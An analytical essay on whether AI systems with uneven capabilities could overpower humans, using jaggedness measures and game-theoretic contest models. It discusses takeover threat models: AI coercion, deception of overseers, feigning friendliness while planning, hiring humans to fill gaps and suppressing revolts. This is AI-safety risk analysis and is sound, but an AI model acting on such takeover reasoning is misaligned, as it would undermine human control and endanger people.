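# Could AI systems with uneven capabilities overpower humans in a conflict?

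## What uneven capabilities are and what overpowering humans would mean

AI systems do some things far better than people and other things worse, an unevenness researchers call jaggedness. This affects whether an AI system, or a group of them, could defeat humans in a conflict. Much of the writing on that question imagines a superintelligence, a machine that outdoes people at practically everything, which makes the question fairly easy to answer. It is harder to answer for a jagged system, which might break into computer networks better than any human team but be unable to repair a pump. Whether an AI system could win is a separate question from whether it would ever turn against people.

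Many people settle the question by pointing to something AI does badly. Set out in steps, their argument runs:

1. No AI system can do X.
2. An AI system would have to do X in order to win a conflict with humans.
3. Therefore, no AI system can win a conflict with humans.

The argument is valid, but nearly all the debate about it concerns whether AI can do X, though the conclusion depends just as much on whether winning requires X. Kaj Sotala addresses the second question in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*. Critics had said that superintelligence is nothing to worry about because intelligence has many dimensions. Sotala replies that an AI would need to excel only in the dimensions that matter for a takeover. Sotala calls such an ability a "crucial capability", meaning one that could give an AI a major or decisive advantage even if the AI is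 weak elsewhere. According to Sotala's longer work, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, these capabilities could appear anywhere on the path from narrow AI to superintelligence.

The reply does not show that an AI with uneven capabilities would win. Someone who argues that AI could take over because it is superhuman at programming is also assuming, without stating it, that programming ability is enough.

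### From Moravec's paradox to the jagged frontier

The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, in 1988. He wrote that it was comparatively easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He argued that seeing and moving had evolved over something like a billion years, and abstract thought over perhaps less than 100,000, so abstract thought should be easier to engineer.

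The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) points out in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A test would take a broad sample of tasks and plot their difficulty for people against their difficulty for machines. Researchers have instead studied the tasks that interest them. They pass over tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, and mostly avoid tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. The paradox looks like a law because the tasks that remain are those on which people and machines differ. Narayanan thinks it has given false comfort about robotics in particular. Computer vision was a standard example of a task that is hard for machines until deep learning produced a sudden jump in object recognition around 2012. So even if AI systems lack physical skills now, the paradox is poor support for the claim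 that they will go on lacking them.

The word "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues released in 2023. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) revisits the trial to mark its journal publication. The researchers randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short introduction to writing prompts. On a product-innovation exercise, the consultants with AI finished 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. On a brand-strategy case in which the decisive clue was in interview notes rather than the spreadsheet, consultants without AI reached the right answer 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with GPT-4 and 60% for those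 who also had the introduction to prompting.

The consultants had no obvious sign that the model would be good at one assignment and misleading on the other, since both resembled their ordinary work. In a conflict, people who judge an AI opponent's abilities by what humans find hard will misjudge them, and the AI's human helpers may trust it on tasks it does badly.

Capabilities can also be uneven within a single kind of task. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a school arithmetic problem about a boy picking kiwis, to which researchers had added the irrelevant remark that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. In 2025 researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse on problems altered like this than on the originals. Later models may well ignore the remark, but a model that does well on average on a type of problem can still fail on particular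 inputs.

### Measuring jaggedness

*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) describes the systematic study of jaggedness as still at an early stage. The most explicit attempt at a measure is in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026), by Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind. It starts from a capability profile, which lists a system's ability levels across different kinds of task. The tasks might be cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, practical skills such as coding, or the things people actually use the models for. Jaggedness is how far the system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human pattern. A system with the same pattern as people counts as smooth.

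To put different tasks on one scale, the method takes the model's score on task *i*, subtracts the human average and divides by the human standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's scores spread. The result is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the model lies above or below the average person (or the average expert, if experts supply the baseline). Some AI scores are so far beyond the human range that they would swamp everything else, so the method clips them at a limit C, for instance 3:

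z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ))

Here xᵢ is the model's score, μᵢ the human average and σᵢ the human standard deviation. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these clipped scores across all N tasks, with z̄′ as their mean:

J = √[ (1/N) Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ]

J ranges from 0 to C. It is 0 if a system beats people by the same margin at every task, or falls short of them by the same margin at every task.

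Morris and colleagues work through an example using two older Google models and two tests, AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition with 15 questions) and ARC-AGI-1 (a set of visual puzzles).

| Model | Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
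| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored far above the human baseline in mathematics and clearly below it in visual reasoning, with a mean z-score of 0.49 and a J of about 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro has a higher mean, 1.38, and a lower J, about 0.91. It is both better and more even because its visual reasoning improved by about 1.5 standard deviations, while its mathematics, already near the top of the test, improved by only 0.3.

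With two tasks, J is half the difference between the two scores, and adding a third could raise or lower it considerably. The example illustrates the method but provides almost no evidence of how jagged these models were overall.

Even a well-measured J would leave out much of what matters in a conflict. Suppose two systems match the human average on three tasks, but on a fourth, one is three standard deviations above it and the other three below. Both have a J of about 1.30, though the first has a strength that might help it win and the second a weakness that might make it lose. Clipping scores at C = 3 also treats an ability slightly beyond that limit the same as one no human could approach. This helps keep the index stable but doesn't help show whether one overwhelming strength could decide a conflict, so the unclipped profile of abilities is more useful for that question.

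A system's capability floor is the level of general competence below which it does not fall on ordinary tasks. Morris and colleagues expect models with a very low floor to have little effect on the world however high their peaks, since a system needs at least some memory and planning to make use of exceptional mathematical ability. They also argue that complex catastrophic acts, such as planning a biological attack, require several skills together, so a rising and smoother floor may be a warning sign. A very jagged specialist might be unable to carry out a plan that spans several domains without people to fill its gaps, and so might pose less risk of escaping control.

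They also see a danger in uneven capabilities. A system with superhuman skill in a narrow field and little common sense could do great damage by pursuing a narrow goal without foreseeing the consequences. They offer no data on which effect is larger and ask for research on it. The reassuring half of their argument also depends on the assumption that the people who fill the gaps in a system's abilities would notice what they were helping with.

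### Whether the unevenness will last

If jaggedness were about to disappear, the question of a jagged opponent would soon become the older one about superintelligence. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans presents a model in which jaggedness persists. The true answers to all possible questions form a randomly wandering line. The AI knows the line at scattered points and estimates the rest as well as anyone could, so its errors are largest in the middle of wide gaps. A bigger AI system knows more points, which improves average quality, but because the points fall at random, some gaps are always much wider than others. Users also meet the wide gaps disproportionately often, because a randomly chosen question is more likely to land in a wide gap than a narrow one. However, the model treats training as a random scattering of knowledge, while real developers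 look for the gaps that hurt them. *The Shape of AI* (Mollick, 2025) notes that mathematical ability improved rapidly once it had become an obvious barrier, and that a single weakness can make a whole task look out of reach until a laboratory fixes it.

*Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, by the policy researcher Helen Toner (2025), gives more concrete reasons to expect AI capabilities to stay uneven. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, and less well for something like business strategy, where results may take years. Some work depends on knowledge that nobody has written down, or on hands and physical presence. Some settings also contain an adversary who is trying to make the AI fail, and Toner names military and national security uses as the extreme case. This last reason is the most relevant to a conflict with humans, because tests in a cooperative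 setting will tend to overstate how well an AI would perform against people who are looking for its mistakes. Toner thinks AI could remain uneven for a long time and still be very disruptive, and that it could eventually surpass people at most or all things. Morris and colleagues likewise allow that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it lacked.

### The human side

People's abilities are uneven too, which is why Morris and colleagues compare models with groups of people rather than with an individual. But people have ways of managing their weaknesses. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) emphasises metacognition, the monitoring of one's own performance, which lets a person notice that something is going wrong and correct it. The paper gives the example of a student who procrastinates, gets a D at midterm and then works harder. It suggests that a lack of such abilities underlies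 much of the jaggedness of current AI.

A more important problem is that the jaggedness index compares AI with people working alone and without tools, which overstates its strength in a conflict. There, the opponent would be organised humanity, with its armies, engineers, computers and quite possibly other AI systems. If a model scores exactly three standard deviations above the average person, and human scores follow the normal bell curve, about one person in 740 still scores higher, or more than ten million people worldwide. A government can find some of them and put them to work together. It can also use different people for each skill, so its abilities are far less uneven than those of any citizen. Organisation has drawbacks, since states quarrel and committees are slow. Even so, tests of AI mostly measure whether a system is better than a human at a task, which doesn't show that it is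 better than humanity at that task.

### Four things "overpower" can mean

Arguments about AI takeover often conflate outcomes that would require very different capabilities from the attacker. There are at least four such outcomes: mass harm, coercion, lasting control, and survival without humans.

Mass harm requires the least, since the attacker need not keep control of anything afterwards or even survive. Sotala notes that whoever is authorised to use a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with only human intelligence. For outcomes on this scale, Sotala defines a "major strategic advantage" as a level of technological and other advantages great enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, where "catastrophic" means serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths. An AI that attacked too early, killed a hundred million people and was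 then destroyed would have had a major strategic advantage even though it lost the conflict.

An AI could also cause mass harm without coming close to causing extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, describes his team's search for ways an AI could kill everyone. They judged that launching all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would most likely leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought a combination of engineered pathogens, or a few hundred megatons of very potent greenhouse gases, might cause extinction, but only with great difficulty and sustained effort.

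Coercion means that the AI gets people to do what it wants by threatening something they fear. The threat has to be believable, and people must be unable to remove it by striking first. Coercion leaves the AI with a living workforce, which is very valuable to a system that cannot do physical work. It can also be partial or temporary. For example, a government might give in to one demand while it looks for the AI's servers.

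Lasting control requires much more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the necessary position a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority great enough to allow complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* explains that this depends on the situation, since a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. The same entry suggests that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction or the threat of it, because the dominant party may have to be safe from future attacks as well as existing ones. An AI with a serious blind spot could perhaps win a short campaign before anyone found the weakness, but to keep control it would have to prevent people from finding that weakness for as long as they were free to look.

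To survive without humans, an AI would have to power, repair and eventually replace its hardware, which people now do. Vermeer's team lists the ability to operate without human support as one condition for extinction, since killing the last survivors would take further action after society had collapsed. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that the AI would not need to hurry, because people who had lost control would probably not regain it and the AI would have billions of years to carry out the rest of its plan. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an AI would need every ability on the first day. But it assumes that the AI would keep control, and while the AI depended on human labour, it would have to keep many people alive, working and obedient.

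Which weaknesses matter therefore depends on the outcome being considered. Being unable to do physical repairs would hardly limit a system's power to threaten a city's water supply through the computers that control it. But if the system killed the people who maintain its data centres, it would stop working when the equipment failed.

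## How strengths and weaknesses combine to decide a contest

Two people could agree on how good an AI system is at every task and still disagree about whether it would win a conflict, because they make different assumptions about how strengths and weaknesses combine. Some people argue that AI can't win because it lacks some ability, which assumes that a side is only as strong as its worst ability. Others argue that AI would win because it is superhuman at programming, which assumes that a side is as strong as its best ability. Each assumption is true of some contests but not others.

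### A formula for combining abilities

Economists use a formula called the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function to describe how inputs such as labour and machinery combine into output. It can also describe how abilities combine. Give a side a score sᵢ on each ability and a weight wᵢ for how much that ability matters, with weights that add up to 1. The side's overall strength M is then

M = (Σ wᵢ sᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

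The exponent p sets how far a strong ability can make up for a weak one. For values of p up to 1, economists express this as an elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − p), which is zero when no amount of one input can replace another and infinite when the inputs are freely interchangeable. As p falls towards minus infinity, M approaches the side's lowest score, as in a weakest-link contest. At p = 1, M is the weighted average of the scores. As p rises towards infinity, M approaches the highest score, as in a best-shot contest.

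Suppose an AI scores 9 in hacking, 9 in persuasion and 1 in repairing machinery, and the humans opposing it score 4 in each. These numbers are invented, and the three skills are weighted equally. The table also includes a slightly weaker AI, which scores 0.5 in repair.

| Rule | p | AI (9, 9, 1) | AI (9, 9, 0.5) | Humans (4, 4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (weakest link) | −∞ | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
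| Harmonic mean | −1 | 2.45 | 1.35 | 4 |
| Geometric mean | 0 (as a limit) | 4.33 | 3.43 | 4 |
| Average | 1 | 6.33 | 6.17 | 4 |
| Maximum (best shot) | ∞ | 9 | 9 | 4 |

The humans score 4 in every row because all three of their scores are 4. The AI loses on the minimum, wins easily on the average and the maximum, and barely wins on the geometric mean, by 4.33 to 4. With equal weights, the side with the larger product of scores has the larger geometric mean, and the products are 9 × 9 × 1 = 81 for the AI and 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 for the humans. Halving the AI's weak score halves its product to 40.5, so its geometric mean falls to 3.43 and it loses. The two sides tie when the weak score is about 0.79.

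Multiplying abilities together is a reasonable model when each ability scales the effect of the others. For instance, the damage from a cyberattack depends on how many systems the attacker reaches, what share of them it disables and how long they stay down. In this model, doubling a strong ability helps exactly as much as doubling a weak one. An AI would gain as much by going from 9 to 18 in hacking as by going from 1 to 2 in repair, and only a score of zero could not be offset by strengths elsewhere.

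The result also depends on the weights. If repair counted for more than 62.5% of the total, the AI would lose even on the weighted average, and on the geometric mean about 37% would be enough. The geometric mean also requires scores with a true zero. Subtracting half a point from every score gives the AI 8.5, 8.5 and 0.5 and the humans 3.5 each. The gaps between the sides stay the same, but the AI now loses on the geometric mean, by 3.31 to 3.5. Test scores rarely have a true zero, and the z-scores behind the jaggedness index can be negative, so nobody can determine the winner just by putting them into the formula.

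*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applied the formula to published scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 on ten cognitive abilities. The model scored 58% on the average, 16% on the geometric mean and 0% on the harmonic mean. Nearly all of the drop comes from its score of zero on one ability, storing long-term memories. A zero would make the geometric mean zero too, so Fourati replaced it with one millionth. A number a thousand times larger would have doubled the 16%. Fourati argues that a measure of general intelligence should penalise such gaps. That seems right for measuring generality, but not for predicting a contest in which long-term memory hardly matters.

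The stronger side doesn't always win. *Group Contests with Complementarities in Efforts* (Kolmar and Rommeswinkel, 2010) uses the formula in a model where a side's chance of winning is its strength divided by the combined strength of all sides. In this model, the AI with scores of 9, 9 and 1 would win 20% of the time under the minimum, 52% under the geometric mean and 69% under the maximum. The paper gives armed forces divided into specialised units as an example of inputs that complement one another, which would put p below 1, but it doesn't estimate p for any real army.

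Real conflicts mix these rules. An AI might need hacking, persuasion and repair together, so that its lowest score decides the contest. But suppose it can do repairs itself at level 1 or pay people to do them at level 5. Only the better option counts, so its repair score becomes 5, and its lowest score now beats the humans' by 5 to 4. Using a strong ability in place of a missing one is called substitution. A gap in an AI's own abilities is therefore weak evidence that it would lose until someone has looked for ways around the gap.

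The formula also ignores how work is arranged. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a study of automation, notes that economic models generally treat tasks as independent and combine them with this formula. It finds that the order of tasks affects the gains from automation, partly because handing work over has a cost. An AI that needed human help with three steps of a plan would presumably find this easier if the steps were consecutive, because scattering them would mean more hand-overs, each with a chance of discovery.

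Groups raise a similar difficulty. In the model firm of *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a coordinator is the worst worker at both coding and writing and would earn only 0.70 working alone. When she joins six specialists, they all become more productive, and the team of seven produces 91.0, or 13.0 each. Nobody could predict that from her coding and writing scores, and it may be just as hard to predict how a group of AI systems will perform from each system's scores.

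### Plans that need every step and plans that need one route

Chances are sometimes easier to estimate than scores. Suppose a takeover plan has five steps, all of which must succeed, and the AI has a 95% chance of succeeding at each of four steps but only a 20% chance at the fifth. If the steps are independent, the plan succeeds with probability 0.95⁴ × 0.20, or about 16%. Raising the four strong steps to 100% would increase this only to 20%, while raising the weak step to 40% would double it to about 33%.

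Suppose an AI has five independent routes to the same goal, each with a 10% chance of success, and needs only one to work. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. That is better than the odds for an AI that must complete five steps and is nearly perfect at four of them but has a 10% chance at the fifth.

The EA Forum's entry on *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* applies the same distinction to AI catastrophe as a whole. It cites Joseph Carlsmith, who treats existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI as requiring six conditions together, and Nate Soares, who treats it as something any one of several conditions could cause. The entry calls both models simplifications, because a disaster could result either from two conditions together or from a third alone.

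Multiplying the steps' probabilities together is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have already succeeded. People often estimate each step on its own and multiply anyway, which amounts to assuming independence. If the steps tend to succeed or fail together, the true chance is higher. However, a plan can't be more likely to succeed than its least likely step, so the plan with a 20% step stays at or below 20% however closely the steps are linked. An even plan with five steps at 70% each also has about a 17% chance if the steps are independent, but the chance could be as high as 70% if the same circumstances decide all of them. Assuming independence can therefore underestimate the even plan's chance by much more than the uneven plan's.

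Correlation has the opposite effect on alternative routes, lowering the chance that at least one succeeds. If all five routes succeed or fail together, having five is no better than having one, and the chance falls from 41% to 10%. If no two can work in the same circumstances, it rises to 50%. A more realistic case is somewhere in between. Suppose the routes work only where people have neglected security, which is true one time in five, and each then has an independent 50% chance. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 19%.

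Correlation of this kind is especially important for a jagged system, because its plans may all depend on the same weak ability. Suppose an AI has five plans of the first kind, each with four steps at 95% and one at 20%. If the plans are fully independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 59%. But if they all share the same 20% step, such as getting a factory built, and the AI either can do it or can't, the chance is 20%. Someone who lists many ways for an AI to take over has therefore shown much less than it seems if they all require the same missing ability. Similarly, a critic who finds a flaw in one plan after another hasn't shown much unless all the plans share that flaw.

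Repeated attempts raise the overall chance of disaster, as extra routes do. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* puts the chance of disaster from a single attempt at advanced AI at 5.25% but the overall chance at around 25%, on the view that developers will have to succeed with a series of systems. Five or six independent attempts would give about that figure. The same arithmetic can help humans. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* recommends a broad set of overlapping plans, so that some plan works even if many of the conditions behind the others turn out to be false. This helps only to the extent that the plans don't all depend on the same condition, such as somebody noticing the attack in time.

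### When the attacker needs only one success

So far the abilities have been parts of a single effort, but each could instead be a separate battlefield with its own winner. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, distinguish objectives that require a side to win every battlefield (weakest-link), at least one (best-shot) or a majority. Suppose the AI with scores of 9, 9 and 1 meets the humans on three battlefields, and its chance of winning each is its score divided by the sum of the two sides' scores. It wins each of its strong battlefields 69% of the time and its weak one 20% of the time. If the results are independent, it has a 92% chance of winning at least one battlefield, a 56% chance of winning a majority and a 10% chance of winning all three.

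Many attacks pair the two extremes. A defender may have to protect every part of a power grid when the attacker can shut it down by destroying any one. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, analysed this contest, and Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, set out the result in full. It rests on these assumptions:

1. There are n targets. The defender gains a prize worth v_D only by holding all of them, and the attacker gains a prize worth v_A by taking at least one.
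2. The two sides choose at the same time how much to spend on each target, and neither gets the money back.
3. Each side's chance of winning a target is its share of the total spending there, and luck at one target is independent of luck at the others.

In equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its plan alone, both sides spread their spending evenly over the targets. If v_D is at least (n − 1)v_A, they spend the following amounts on each:

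attacker: v_A² v_Dⁿ / (v_A + v_D)ⁿ⁺¹

defender: v_A v_Dⁿ⁺¹ / (v_A + v_D)ⁿ⁺¹

The ratio of the defender's committed resources to the attacker's is v_D/v_A, so the defender holds each target with probability v_D/(v_A + v_D) and all n targets with probability [v_D/(v_A + v_D)]^n.

Suppose a defender must hold all four targets to win a prize of 200, while an attacker needs to take only one to win a prize of 40. The defender spends five times as much as the attacker, about 16.1 on each target against 3.2, and wins each with a probability of 83%. But the probability of holding all four is 48%, so the attacker wins the contest slightly more often than not.

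If the defender's prize, v_D, is less than (n − 1)v_A, where n is the number of targets and v_A is the attacker's prize, the defender fights with probability v_D/((n − 1)v_A) and otherwise gives up and spends nothing. Its expected payoff is zero. With eleven targets and equal prizes, it would give up nine times in ten. Clark and Konrad conclude that with enough targets the defender's payoff falls to zero even if it has an advantage at each of them.

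The attacker's best plan changes if there is no luck and whoever spends more on a target is sure to win it. The attacker then attacks at most one target, chosen at random, while the defender covers either all of them or none. Kovenock and colleagues tested both versions on 96 students at Purdue University, using four targets, a defender's prize of 200 and an attacker's prize of 40 or 80. With luck, the attackers won 51% of the time when their prize was 40 and 68% when it was 80. Without luck, they won 33% and 68%. These win rates are fairly close to the theory's predictions, but the attackers' methods were less close. In the version with luck, they should have attacked all four targets, but more than half the time they attacked one or none. Attacking so few did worse than attacking all four once the researchers set aside cases of extreme overspending, though the difference was small with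 those cases included. A real attacker might also make the mistake of attacking too few targets.

In this model, either the AI or the humans could be the best-shot attacker, the side that needs only one success against an opponent that must defend everything. The AI has that role in some kinds of mass harm, where a single release of a pathogen could be enough. But an AI trying to take control also has things to defend. If it depends on electricity, chips and human technicians, people may be able to stop it by cutting off any one of these, and then the humans are the best-shot attacker. The advantage goes to whichever side can cause a loss the other cannot recover from.

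The defender's chances also depend on whether attacks on different targets succeed or fail independently. When every target runs the same software, the attacker's method will tend to work on all of them or on none. In the example above, perfect correlation would raise the defender's chance of holding all four targets from 48% to 83% if spending stayed the same, but the defender would lose all four whenever it lost any.

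### Dividing a fixed budget between battlefields

In Clark and Konrad's contest, each side can spend as much as it thinks the prize is worth. In a fight for survival, both sides would spend everything they had, so their budgets would matter more than how much they valued winning. The Colonel Blotto game, which Émile Borel described in 1921, models this case. Two sides divide fixed budgets among n battlefields without seeing each other's choices. The side that sends the larger force to a battlefield wins it, and each side tries to win as many battlefields as possible.

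*The Colonel Blotto game* (Roberson, 2006) solves the game for unequal budgets. If the weaker side's budget is a fraction r of the stronger side's, and r is more than 2/n, where n is the number of battlefields, the weaker side wins a fraction r/2 of the battlefields on average. It abandons a random share of them, 1 − r on average, and fights for the rest on equal terms. With half the stronger side's budget, it abandons an average of half the battlefields and wins half of the others, or a quarter of the total. The stronger side has to put something everywhere because it doesn't know which battlefields its opponent has abandoned.

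When r is below 2/n, the weaker side wins a share smaller than r/2. *Errata* (Roberson, 2010) gives that share as 2/n − 2/(n²r) for values of r from 1/(n − 1) to 2/n. When r is 1/n or less, the weaker side wins nothing, because the stronger side can match the weaker side's entire budget on every battlefield. The economist Lawrence Friedman had earlier solved a version in which a side's chance of winning each battlefield equals its share of the forces there. In that version, both sides send forces to every battlefield, and the weaker side wins a fraction r/(1 + r) of them on average. The table shows the average number of battlefields the weaker side wins out of ten.

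| Weaker side's budget, as a share of the stronger side's | Larger force always wins | With luck |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 15% | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.9 |

Luck helps the weaker side in every row where the budgets differ, but information could help it more. If the stronger side spread its budget evenly over ten battlefields, and a side with half the budget could see this before committing its own forces, the weaker side could win four of them. If the stronger side could see the weaker side's plan instead, it could send more forces to every battlefield and win them all. An AI that was very good at gathering intelligence and deceiving its opponents might therefore do much better than its resources suggest.

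Winning a war may require winning a majority of battlefields or particular ones, so the average number won doesn't give the chance of winning the war. In 2010, Kovenock and Roberson described the majority version of the Colonel Blotto game, without luck, as largely unsolved. A more basic problem with applying the model to a jagged AI is that each side in the game has one kind of resource, which is equally useful everywhere. An AI with spare computing power could put more of it into hacking, but couldn't necessarily turn it into working pumps. Humans have the same problem to a lesser degree, since a government can retrain a soldier as a technician, but not overnight. The less a side can shift its resources between uses, the more its original strengths and weaknesses decide where it wins.

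Kovenock and Roberson also consider a technology that adds the same force to every battlefield at once, such as a better command centre. In their example, only one side can buy it, and its price c is less than the cost nI of adding force I to each of the n battlefields separately. On average, that side gains the saving, nI − c, and its opponent gains nothing. Software is somewhat like this, because an improvement can be copied to every machine that runs it. But the model assumes that every battlefield benefits equally, and software that models computer networks better would do little for a robot with poor hands.

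### Numbers against effectiveness

Humans greatly outnumber AI systems on some counts, such as hands, and AI systems might outnumber humans on others, such as copies working on one problem. Lanchester's laws, which the British engineer Frederick Lanchester and the Russian M. Osipov worked out independently during the First World War, describe how numbers trade against individual effectiveness. Let A and B be the sizes of two forces, and α and β the rates at which one member of each puts enemies out of action. If everyone can aim at anyone, then

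dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA

It follows that αA² − βB² stays constant throughout the battle, so side A wins if αA² is greater than βB². Under this square law, a side's strength grows with the square of its numbers but only in proportion to its individual effectiveness. A side outnumbered three to one needs more than nine times its opponent's individual effectiveness to win. If 3,000 soldiers fight 1,000 equally effective ones, the larger force wipes out the smaller and has about 2,830 left.

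When forces can concentrate their fire, strength depends on the square of their numbers because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more people. If the fighters can only meet one at a time, as in a line of spearmen, the second advantage disappears and strength is simply numbers multiplied by effectiveness. A side outnumbered three to one then needs three times the enemy's effectiveness instead of nine. Under the square law, it can get the same reduction by splitting the enemy into three equal parts and fighting them one after another. An AI that could keep its opponents from communicating or cooperating would need less superiority in much the same way.

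If Lanchester's square law applied to AI systems, doubling the number of copies would quadruple their combined strength, while doubling the skill of each copy would only double it. But the law only holds if every copy acts on the same opponent at the same time, and a thousand copies trying to get through the same locked door aren't a thousand times as effective as one.

The square law covers a narrow kind of fighting, in which each unit can put only one enemy out of action at a time and losses build up gradually. It fails for machine guns, unguided artillery and nuclear weapons, and presumably for an engineered pathogen too. It also leaves out terrain, surprise and surrender, and force ratios are poor predictors of who won actual battles. Naval analysts use a different model for missiles, which arrive in salvos that the defender can partly shoot down. If a fleet can intercept eight missiles,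 ten incoming missiles produce two hits and twelve produce four, so firing a fifth more missiles doubles the hits. When a salvo is close to the limit of what the defender can intercept, a small advantage can be decisive, especially for the side that fires first, because it can sink enemy ships before they fire.

### Recovery, learning and repeated rounds

These models mostly describe a single exchange that decides the winner. In a real conflict, the loser of an exchange can often repair the damage and fight again. Suppose the network in the four-target example could survive losing any one target, because the defender had spare capacity or could make repairs quickly. If both sides spent the same as before, the attacker would have to take at least two targets, and its chance of success would fall from 52% to about 13%. Both sides would probably change their spending, so the 13% is only a rough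 guide, but much of the attacker's advantage came from assuming that the loss of one target would defeat the defender.

Learning between attempts can matter as much. Five independent attempts with a 10% chance each give a 41% chance of at least one success. If people learn enough from each failure to halve the chance of the next attempt, that figure falls to about 18%. The attacker may learn too, in which case later attempts are more dangerous. Which side gains depends partly on what a failure reveals. A failed break-in may show the defenders a security hole they can close in a day, whereas an AI's inability to handle some kind of situation may take much longer to correct, if the AI can retrain itself at all during a conflict.

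Some economists have modelled wars as sequences of battles. In Konrad and Kovenock's *Equilibrium and Efficiency in the Tug-of-War* (2006), two sides fight successive battles until one wins the war. Their *Multi-battle contests* (2006) studies a race with a prize for winning each stage as well as a prize for winning overall, so a side with little hope of final victory may still have a reason to fight for the next stage. But both papers model how much effort opponents make when they know each other's strength. These models don't fit well when an opponent's weaknesses are unknown at the start, as a jagged AI's probably would be.

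After taking control, an AI would become the defender and would have to defeat every revolt to stay in power. If the chance of a successful revolt were 1% each year, independent of other years, the AI would have only a 37% chance of staying in control for a century. It could improve those odds by using its position to make revolt harder each year, which is one reason to expect the early years to be the most dangerous for it.

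## Which abilities an AI would need to defeat humans

Some writers on AI takeover think a few very strong abilities would be enough to defeat humans. Others think an AI would have to be good at most of what a state or a large company does. The two groups often have different outcomes in mind. They also don't always distinguish between being able to do something and being better at it than everyone else.

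### Bostrom's six superpowers

The best-known list of such abilities comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom expected AI systems to have very uneven skills and picked out six "superpowers" that would particularly help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, gives the purpose of each.

| Superpower | What an AI could use it for |
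|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals despite opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support and steering what people do |
| Hacking | Stealing money, hardware and infrastructure, and escaping human control |
| Technology research | Developing weapons, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover |

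Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. This is a much higher standard than beating the best human. Suppose an AI can do as much hacking as 10,000 experts, while the rest of the world has 100,000 experts whose AI tools double their output. The AI would beat any person and probably any team, but it wouldn't have the hacking superpower, because everyone else combined could do twenty times as much hacking.

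The high standard for what counts as a superpower makes it more plausible that an AI with one would win, but less plausible that any AI will have one. Someone who cites Bostrom's list and then a test on which an AI beat human experts is using two different standards.

In the takeover story in Bostrom's chapter, the AI also has more than one superpower by the time it attacks. A narrow strength in AI research is enough for it to start. It becomes the main force behind its own improvement and perhaps develops whichever superpowers it lacked. It then makes a long-term plan while pretending to be friendly, and acts openly only at the end. If self-improvement turned out to be slow, or to work only for skills that a computer can check, the story would not show that a jagged AI could win.

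Bostrom also argues that a "wise singleton" could take over much of the reachable universe even if it were strong in only a few narrow areas. A wise singleton is an agent that is patient, careful about existential risks, internally united and without opponents. On the same assumptions, humanity's present intelligence would be enough too. An AI in a conflict with humans would have opponents, so the claim has little bearing on that case.

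Bostrom argued that humans dominate the planet because of a slight expansion of the mental abilities other animals have. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared had brought no such power. Bostrom also compared the gap between a superintelligent computer and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse, since elephants are presumably much cleverer than mice but don't rule over them.

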